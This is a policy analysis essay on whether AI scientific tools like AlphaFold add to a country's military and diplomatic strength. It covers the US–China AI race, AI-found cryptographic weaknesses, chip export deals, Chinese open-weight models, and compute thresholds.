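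Security analysts often combine the two versions. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote around 2024 that China's plans for AI threatened all liberal societies. His military examples are more modest, and include drone swarms and an AI program that laid out a warship's electrical system in about a day instead of a year. He also cited a forecast that China would account for a third of the world's spending on generative AI by 2027, or about $13 billion. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so meeting that forecast would not put China ahead of them.

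### How the race entered American policy

DeepMind helped start the AI race before it built AlphaFold. In May 2017 its program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Herman says the defeat galvanised China, and less than two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The plan alarmed American defence and technology circles, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2020 the first Trump White House announced a strategy for emerging technologies and called American dominance in science and technology vital to economic and national security. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access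 to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first.

The Biden and Trump administrations both saw AI as a race with China, but they defined winning differently. Biden's officials feared that China would reach artificial general intelligence first, so they tried to deny it chips. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The Trump administration has also used the race as a reason to remove rules at home. The two administrations drew nearly opposite conclusions about exports, which suggests that believing in a race isn't enough to determine what a country should restrict.

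### Did companies sell the idea?

Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the race with China because it served their interests. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a Californian bill on safety testing, claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

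A company may profit from warning about a foreign rival, but the warning may still be true. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China. The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants looser ones. The September call for a slowdown is hard to explain as an attempt to promote racing, although large companies can also benefit from rules that burden smaller ones.

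China's actions are a better test of the warning than who benefits from it. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general intelligence. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national project would probably require. This evidence weakens the claim that China is racing for a decisive advantage, though it isn't conclusive, because secret projects don't appear in published plans. It does little to weaken the more modest version of the claim, because China has said openly since 2017 that it wants to lead in AI, and AI in every factory and shipyard could strengthen its armed forces even without general intelligence.

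### Where AlphaFold fits in

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can speed up part of science, though its effect on which proteins biologists study is clearer than its effect on how much research they produce. The AI Action Plan lists protein structures among the things AI can already generate, but warns that predictions are "of little use" unless scientists can also do more experiments.

There is much less evidence that AlphaFold has made any country richer, and almost none so far on whether it affects military or diplomatic strength. The August 2026 strategy leaves biotechnology off its list of the 12 technologies that matter most on the battlefield, although officials add it for defence against biological weapons.

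The other steps depend on the restriction and how rivals would respond, and AlphaFold's scientific success doesn't show what either would be. A rule aimed at the models that cost the most to train might not cover a system that cost as little as AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold's predictions are also free to laboratories in almost every country. If DeepMind had never built it, biologists in China would have gone without it too, so both countries could have lost a lot with little change in the balance between them.

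## Does a lead in science become military strength?

Science can strengthen an army directly, through better medicines, materials, sensors and codebreaking, or indirectly, by enlarging the economy that pays for it. Either way, the army has to adopt the new technology, which armies are often slow to do. AlphaFold provides very little evidence on any of this. General-purpose models began to provide some in 2026, when they found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

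### Protecting soldiers from disease

Medicine is the military use closest to what AlphaFold does. In March 2020, Covid-19 spread through the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and infected about 1,270 of its 4,800 sailors. The ship spent most of the next two months in port at Guam.

The Pentagon pays Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, to develop antibodies by computer. Its best-known result is a new version of an antibody in Evusheld, a two-antibody drug that protected people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. Omicron, the variant that appeared in late 2021, largely escaped the drug. Thomas Desautels and colleagues used machine learning and physics simulations to search about 10^17 possible versions of the antibody, and tested 376 of them experimentally. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the best one worked against the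 early Omicron strains and protected mice.

By then the virus had changed. The US regulator had withdrawn its authorisation for Evusheld in January 2023 because most variants then circulating escaped the drug. AstraZeneca, which makes Evusheld, replaced it with a different antibody, sipavibart, which European regulators approved in January 2025, when many circulating variants could already escape it too. The computer search made design much faster, but trials, manufacturing and approval still took longer than the virus took to change.

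AlphaFold had no obvious role in the redesign, since laboratories had already published an experimental structure of the original antibody attached to the virus. Desautels and colleagues also published their result for anyone to read. An army would gain an advantage from work like this only if it could make the drug and get it to its troops sooner than a rival could.

### Materials, sensors and simulations

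Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, has made the most direct attempt to treat AlphaFold as a military matter. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) asked when an analyst ten years earlier would have expected three recent advances. Accuracy on the hardest proteins at CASP rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that pace it would have reached AlphaFold's level in the 2070s. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, ran up to 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that would have taken until 2045 if computers doubled in speed every 18 months. Chemists were finding about 2,500 stable inorganic compounds a year when AI predicted nearly 400,000, about 160 years' worth.

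Generous and colleagues connect protein structures to biosecurity; new materials to tank armour, stealth and hypersonic missiles; and fast simulation to weapons design. They worry about timing because defence planners buy equipment that has to last for decades, so they have to guess what science will make possible by the time it is retired.

The three examples are not equally strong. The 400,000 compounds are predictions, and chemists who examined Google DeepMind's list found few that were new, credible and useful. Weather is also an easier subject for AI than a nuclear explosion. Forecasters have decades of observations from around the world, whereas the United States carried out only about a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. An AI model of a warhead would have to learn largely from older simulations, so although it could run much faster than they do, it would repeat their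 mistakes.

OpenAI published a related paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with senior American security officials and scientists. (Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent.) Its main example is submarines. The US Navy's twelve new Columbia-class submarines, which should serve until late this century, carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack because an enemy can't find them. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130. Before the last of the twelve had gone on patrol, the submarines would face sensors that would otherwise have arrived only after their planned retirement.

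Navies can find a submarine by detecting how its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances but must be kept very cold, so a material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make them easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows some promise in the search for such materials but has produced no confirmed breakthrough. Even a large success might help less than expected, because the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would detect the same submarine only ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise in the sea would reduce that range further.

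Neither paper claims that any of this has happened. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warned that a country with one would keep it secret. Pruet and colleagues thought the case that AI will substantially advance science was getting stronger, but admitted there were "very few measurements of its impact". Both papers call for more of the kind of work their authors' employers do, which is a reason to give these admissions more weight than the scenarios.

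### Weaknesses in encryption

Codebreaking suits AI much better than medicine or materials science does, because it needs no laboratory and answers are easy to check. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but there is no known practical way to recover them from the result. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difficulty. Anyone who claims to have recovered the primes can prove it by multiplying them.

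In 2025, Generous and colleagues used a hypothetical example from codebreaking to show how AI agents could change the cost of research. They supposed that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At those prices, the agents would cost less per successful idea even if each of their ideas were a million times less likely to work.

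Results followed within a year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a further attack, this one on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new "post-quantum" methods designed to resist future quantum computers. It would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

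In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said that the official post-quantum standards are safe and that the public faces no immediate threat. They also said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

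Three days before that statement, American agencies warned that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later.

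*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration privately asked the companies to pause this research. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

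If VandeHei's account is right, American security officials thought that slowing one kind of AI research would make the country safer, which counts against the claim that slowing AI always weakens a country. But their reason was specific to that kind of research. A mathematical attack may be only a few pages long, so a thief could steal the whole benefit. The benefit of a new drug or missile is harder to steal because the thief also needs a factory.

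### Would a pause have helped?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, opposes slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose and when. But she separates this from slowing the discoveries themselves, for two reasons. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts mean less well-founded trust. And nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

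The companies' experience supports her second point. Two rival laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that anyone with a strong enough model could have made the discoveries. The best open Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. If China would soon make the same discoveries on its own, a pause would mainly reduce the United States' warning time.

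The case for a pause is stronger once the warning is public, because replacement standards already exist and operators can adopt them without knowing exactly how the old ones fail. Further research would mainly produce a working attack that someone could steal. It might also show which systems to replace first or reveal flaws in the new standards, but those benefits are hard to judge while the findings are secret.

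The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging whether a switch to new encryption will come soon enough to protect secrets from quantum computers. If the years a message must stay secret plus the years the switch will take add up to more than the years until somebody breaks the old encryption, some secrets will leak. Suppose a navy's plans must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes four, and a rival breaks the old encryption in twelve. The total is fourteen years, so plans sent in the last two years before the switch will still need to be secret when the rival becomes able to read them. A federal order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

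It is unclear whether the discovery gave the United States a military advantage. If only one country knows about a weakness in its rivals' encryption, it can read their messages. The public warning gives those rivals a strong reason to change their encryption too, although messages they sent earlier may still be readable. The clearest gain is defensive and goes to whoever changes their encryption first.

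The discoveries also came from new models the companies had not yet released, and AlphaFold could not have made any of them. They are evidence that general-purpose AI can affect military security directly, but they do not strengthen the military case for AlphaFold-style tools.

### Factories and the Second World War

Most scientific discoveries never go into a weapon. They would add to military strength mainly through the economy, and the Second World War is the usual historical evidence for this.

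Germany and Japan did well early in the Second World War against countries with larger economies, partly because their forces were better trained and some of their equipment was better. Japan's Zero fighter outclassed the Allied aircraft it met in 1941. The economic historian Mark Harrison concluded that quality counted for less as the war went on, because the Allies could survive mistakes, replace their losses and build far more of everything. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch use this history to argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. They point out that America's war production grew out of civilian industry, especially car making, and supplied two thirds of what the Allies needed.

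Numbers matter so much partly because they count twice. An army with twice as many guns does twice as much damage, and each shot the enemy lands destroys half as large a share of it. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked this out during the First World War. In his model, the fighting strength of a force is

quality × (number)²

so a force outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective to break even. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japan about 28,000. Had those two fleets met in a single battle, Japan's aircraft would have had to be nearly 12 times as good. The rule assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone else, which is rarely true, so it overstates the effect. But it shows why a modest technical lead could not make up for a much smaller industry.

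This supports the argument that economic growth matters for military strength, but gives little support to the argument that AlphaFold does. The tool has added almost nothing measurable to any country's output so far. Even if AI as a whole made an economy about 16% larger after ten years, which is the optimistic estimate, the effect on its army would be fairly ordinary. A country that spends 3% of its income on defence could spend 16% more without raising that share, but it could get about the same increase without AI by raising the share to 3.5%.

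The history also doesn't fit the present rivalry well. China now produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, about twice the American share. If industrial scale decides long wars, America's problem is a shortage of factories and shipyards, and better science would help mainly by making them more productive.

A short war might end before industry could affect the outcome. In 1940 Britain and France together had a larger economy than Germany, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. The American factories of 1942 mattered because the war lasted until 1945. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would have to fight the first weeks with the weapons they already had. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2023 that the United States could run out of some long-range missiles in less than a week. Peacetime industry would still affect the size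 of the missile stockpile, but a discovery made in the year the war began would come too late to increase it.

Economic size would matter even less in a nuclear war. A country that can lose its largest cities in an hour has no time to outproduce its enemy, and a much smaller economy can afford enough warheads to destroy those cities. The deciding factor is whether enough warheads would survive a first strike. A few scientific advances, above all a reliable way to find submarines, could change how many survive, but general economic growth would not.

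Prasad and Welch also worry that China's leaders might attack Taiwan if they saw themselves as briefly level with the United States and expected to fall behind again. One of their examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked in 1941 partly because they expected their position to worsen as the American advantage grew. But this example also counts against a race, because an America pulling steadily ahead in AI could put China under the same pressure. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a country that trails permanently has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage suddenly.

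### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading important technologies through their economies, and that inventing them first matters much less. He contrasts this with the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

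Ding's best example is Germany, and it involves chemistry, a field close to AlphaFold's. Before 1914 German universities led the world in the subject, and German companies dominated synthetic dyes, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American firms adopted in industry after industry, from guns to sewing machines to bicycles. American colleges produced fewer great scientists than German ones, but they trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the machines to work.

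The theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which nearly every industry can use. It rests on only a few historical cases, which have many other possible explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market, abundant resources and millions of immigrants, and it would probably have overtaken Britain eventually, regardless of what its colleges taught.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces' adoption of an innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much they have to change to use it. High costs mostly keep out poor countries. The need for organisational change can hold back rich countries too, since it may threaten the careers and habits of the people in charge, and whoever makes the change first gets a longer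 lead.

Britain had an early technical lead in aircraft carriers but did not turn it into a lasting military lead. It completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But its navy did not control its own aircraft for most of the next two decades, and its admirals mainly expected carriers to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force, which required new tactics, new training and officers who understood flying. By 1942 both were far ahead of Britain.

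AlphaFold 2 was also invented in Britain, but military laboratories almost anywhere can use it for free and with little reorganisation. By Horowitz's reasoning, an innovation this cheap and easy to adopt should spread quickly and give nobody a lasting lead.

AlphaFold spread quickly, and most CASP entrants were building on it by 2024. One of the winning teams in 2026 came partly from the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. The United States has restricted exports to that centre since 2015, saying it believed the centre's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. Britain's head start gave it no visible power to keep the technology from anyone, and DeepMind did not try to do so.

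None of the strategies and papers discussed here documents a military advantage that any country has gained from AlphaFold itself. Generous and colleagues come closest by calling protein folding relevant to biosecurity, but they give no case of an army using it. Ding would expect little military gain from AlphaFold because it serves only one part of science, and Horowitz would expect little because everyone has it. The lack of a documented advantage fits both theories but is a weak test of either, since a simpler explanation is that knowing a protein's shape is not much use in a war.

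General-purpose models should matter more on both counts. Nearly every industry and every branch of an army could use them, and using them well would mean changing how people plan, buy and command. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an army that can't adopt AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Generous and colleagues complained in 2025 that American defence laboratories could barely use the most powerful models, because they lacked computers and buying anything took so long. They also thought China had linked its AI companies to its army much more closely. If they were right, the United States could gain a good deal of strength from the models it already had.

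### What the American programmes promise

Two American initiatives are based on the assumption that a lead in science will become a lead in power. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, reported in April 2025 that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology and that America had about three years to respond. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years and wanted the government to speed up American work and slow China's. The commission expected biotechnology to have a breakthrough like ChatGPT, and warned that if China made it first, the United States would never catch up.

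AlphaFold is a good test of that warning because it is the closest biology has come to such a breakthrough. Researchers elsewhere caught up within a few years because DeepMind published its methods and the training data were public. A company or government that kept its methods and data secret might hold its lead for longer. But the commission's "never" is justified only if rivals could not repeat the work, and AlphaFold gives no reason to think they couldn't.

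Congress included several of the commission's proposals in the defence law it passed in December 2025, but the administration's 2026 list of key battlefield technologies omits biotechnology.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is broader. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and AI models of its 17 national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, which would take growth of about 7% a year. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems for the mission, in areas such as fusion, materials and nuclear security. Trump's order gave the department until August 2026 to show a first version of the system working on at least one of them.

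Even if research becomes twice as productive, weapons may not arrive twice as fast. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If a new sensor needs six years of research and then twelve years of testing, purchasing and installation, halving the research time would bring it to the fleet in 15 years instead of 18. A rival that spent the full six years on research but only eight on testing, purchasing and installation would have it in 14.

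## Do scientific tools bring diplomatic strength?

Diplomatic strength is the ability to get other states to agree to something without using force. The security argument assumes that a lead in science adds to it, because other countries will make concessions to get new technology. A scientific tool could add to it in four ways, and each should leave a visible sign:

| Way | How it would work | Sign that it is happening |
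|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | People abroad benefit from the tool and think better of the country that supplied it | Opinion of the country improves, and governments support it when they have nothing else to gain |
| Dependence | Other countries can't easily replace the tool | They avoid policies that might lead the supplier to cut them off |
| Standards | Other countries adopt the supplier's formats, tests or rules | Their laws and purchasing rules copy the supplier's |
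| Bargaining | The supplier offers access in return for something else | A deal exchanges access for a concession |

Heavy use of a tool does not by itself bring diplomatic strength to the country where it began. Governments all over the world run the Linux operating system, which a Finnish student started in 1991, but this has not given Finland any power over them.

A supplier also can't easily use the same tool both to earn other countries' goodwill and to make them dependent. Giving the tool away earns goodwill, but if those countries can keep it whatever they do, the supplier has nothing to withhold.

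### Who gets the credit for AlphaFold?

AlphaFold should earn goodwill abroad. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold Database, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. They also describe two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and have published 15 papers.

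The figure of three million users may be too high. Frontier Economics found that 41 million internet addresses visited EMBL-EBI's website in 2024, but one person can use many addresses. After adjusting for this, it estimated 520,000 direct users a year for all of EMBL-EBI's data. Even if 520,000 new people had arrived every year since July 2021 and all had used the AlphaFold Database, the total by November 2025 would be about 2.3 million, though Frontier Economics considers its estimate a lower bound. Google DeepMind's figures also aren't broken down by country. "Low- and middle-income" usually includes China, India and Brazil, so many of the million users could be in large countries that already have strong laboratories.

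These users would probably credit Google, and it is unclear whether they would also credit Britain, the United States or Europe as a whole. DeepMind is in London, but its parent company is American. EMBL-EBI is near Cambridge, but it is part of an intergovernmental laboratory with 29 member states. EMBL-EBI's major funders include the British research agency, the European Commission and the US National Institutes of Health.

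The political scientists Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood found in 2014 that American spending on HIV treatment abroad had improved opinions of the United States in the countries that received it. They argued that aid improves a donor's image when it is effective and visible. The HIV programme kept millions of people alive, and many of them knew the United States was paying for it. AlphaFold helps a small profession do its research, so any effect on public opinion is probably too small to detect.

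AlphaFold gives a government even less diplomatic strength in the other three ways. Anyone can download the predictions and use them commercially, so no state can threaten to take them away. Google has more control over the AlphaFold Server, which runs AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial researchers, but a country that lost access could use versions built by other groups. EMBL-EBI helps set standards for biological data, but it works with research communities around the world, and no single government controls it. British, Emirati and Singaporean state funds bought shares in Isomorphic Labs, a company, and this may be the closest AlphaFold has come to a bargain between states.

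Britain probably gained some prestige from AlphaFold, since it was developed in London and Hassabis is British. But it is hard to name anything another government has agreed to as a result.

### Chips for allies

Advanced chips are a better test of the argument, because the US government can block their export. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) says the Biden administration's last major rule on AI chips was partly meant to provide leverage for deals between countries. The Trump administration dropped that rule but has made several such deals.

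The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which helped the United States in a war and then gained easier access to AI chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that on 10 July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy the chips without a licence. In the official notice, the United States praised the country's "key role advancing U.S. interests" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. But Freifeld adds that, according to the Commerce Department, the two countries had worked together against Iran for decades, so the Emirates might well have helped without the prospect of chips.

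Qatar's deal came four months later. On 15 November, Qatar and eight other partners joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Eight days later, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The deal sets rules on who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. American officials will monitor compliance.

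This is real influence, since Qatar accepted American oversight of equipment on its own territory. The other apparent gains are less certain. The department links the chips to an economic partnership from May 2025 worth "at least $1.2 trillion", but that is more than five times what Qatar produces in a year, so much of the money may never arrive. The declaration also required little of its signatories. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) describes a "common understanding" about which technologies need protection and a proposal for five working groups. American oversight may not be very effective yet either. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* warns of significant loopholes in the Gulf states, even after new American rules in November.

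Those rules rely on threats more than rewards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report what they send. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing in the export control system. If these governments tighten their own checks over the next year or two, that will be fairly good evidence that dependence on American chips gives the United States influence.

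The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI systems, from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration says the aim is for the world's AI infrastructure to run on American "technology, standards, and values". The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* likewise argues that American standards will spread along with American technology.

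Companies submitted 78 applications to join this export programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups of companies. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American commercial diplomats will offer their products to foreign governments from a "menu", with faster export reviews and help getting federal finance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) But selection is not an export contract, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), so the programme still has to find buyers for these companies' products.

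Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program will mostly approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The United States has the most to gain in countries where China is a credible alternative, but those countries also most want to avoid relying on either side. They add that visible US government involvement could put buyers off in many places.

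Foreign buyers have recent reasons to be cautious. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Cutting off supply shows a country's leverage, but it also gives customers a reason to find a second supplier. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also warns that using export controls as a bargaining tool in trade talks could damage the controls' credibility.

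The customer's cost of switching limits a supplier's leverage. Suppose a country would lose $3 billion by replacing American AI with a slightly worse alternative. To keep its access, it might make a concession costing $2 billion, but it should refuse one costing $4 billion. As the alternatives get better and cheaper, Washington can obtain only smaller concessions.

### Chinese models in American companies

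The main alternatives are Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare reports that these models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models there in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users.

China's State Council has given an instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning users find it hard to leave.

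The two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report in November 2026 after investigating how American companies use these models. The three examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of the first two. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months. The chairmen want public support for American competitors, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the usage figures came from the companies, which had little reason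 to exaggerate.

This use gives Beijing less leverage than it might seem. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. If China cut them off, the models they have already downloaded would keep working, a protection Anthropic's customers did not have in June. DoorDash could keep using the old model for the six months it needed to replace it.

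China could still withhold future models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Withholding them might give China more leverage over companies that need the newest version, but would also weaken the main reason for choosing Chinese models.

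Chinese open-weight models have so far created ill will in Washington. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes an earlier bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The chairmen compare the Chinese models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is a good warning about cost. But American policy towards China became harsher while the equipment was still in use, which also suggests that selling useful technology to a rival doesn't win its agreement.

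But the United States is the hardest country for China to win over. The House investigation concentrated on American companies, and a government in Africa or South-East Asia with no AI companies to protect might be more grateful for free models.

### Influence through safety rules

A country can also gain influence by persuading others to accept common rules, and it may not need the most advanced technology to do so. Canada was not a leading military power in 1996, when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines within about a year. In December 1997, 122 countries signed one in Ottawa. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all of the most capable models.

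Britain did get both of them to sign a declaration at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should work together on the risks. Britain also set up a government institute to test advanced models. Within about a year, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others had similar institutes, which is what one would expect if Britain was influencing standards.

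The Bletchley declaration required nothing of its signatories, though, and the agreement did not last. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The European Union has gone further and passed a binding law, the AI Act. Foreign companies have to follow it if they want to sell in Europe, and some may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. Europe has few leading AI companies, so this influence comes from its market of about 450 million people. But the influence has limits. In November 2025, after complaints from companies and the Trump administration, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main requirements.

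These cases suggest that restricting AI need not weaken a country diplomatically and may sometimes strengthen it. Technical leadership may still matter, though. Britain's offer to test models was more valuable because it could hire people who understood them, many from the AI companies in London. If a country restricted AI so heavily that its experts left, other governments might have less reason to listen to it.

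### Measuring influence

Most of the figures are counts of users, chips or signatures. To measure diplomatic strength, researchers would have to estimate what other governments would have done without the technology, which is much harder.

There is good evidence that the United States has used foreign aid to buy diplomatic influence. Countries take turns in the temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council, and their votes become more valuable during their two-year terms. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a seat, then fell back when it left. Their finding doesn't show how many votes the money changed.

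There is no comparison this clean for AI, because the chip deals are few and recent, and the Gulf states involved were already American partners. A study could compare how countries vote or regulate before and after they get access, but governments supply countries partly because they expect them to be friendly, so it would be hard to tell cause from effect.

Some diplomatic uses of AI may leave no public sign. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, and say that one important unknown is what would enable it to negotiate better than people. A government with better forecasts could judge more accurately how much the other side would concede and get better terms, without anyone outside the talks knowing why. General-purpose models might help in this way, but AlphaFold could not.

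## Would proposed restrictions reach tools like AlphaFold?

Most current proposals would not affect AlphaFold 2, because they cover only models trained with far more computing power, or AI with abilities that AlphaFold lacks. AlphaFold 3 comes closer to some of the limits. Rules written specifically for biology are the most likely to affect either version. General-purpose models seem likely to add more to national strength than AlphaFold does, so how much a restriction would weaken a country depends heavily on which of the two it slows.

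### Compute thresholds

Many AI laws and proposals rely on a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, while developers can estimate the number of calculations in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators mostly have to trust the developers' own figures.

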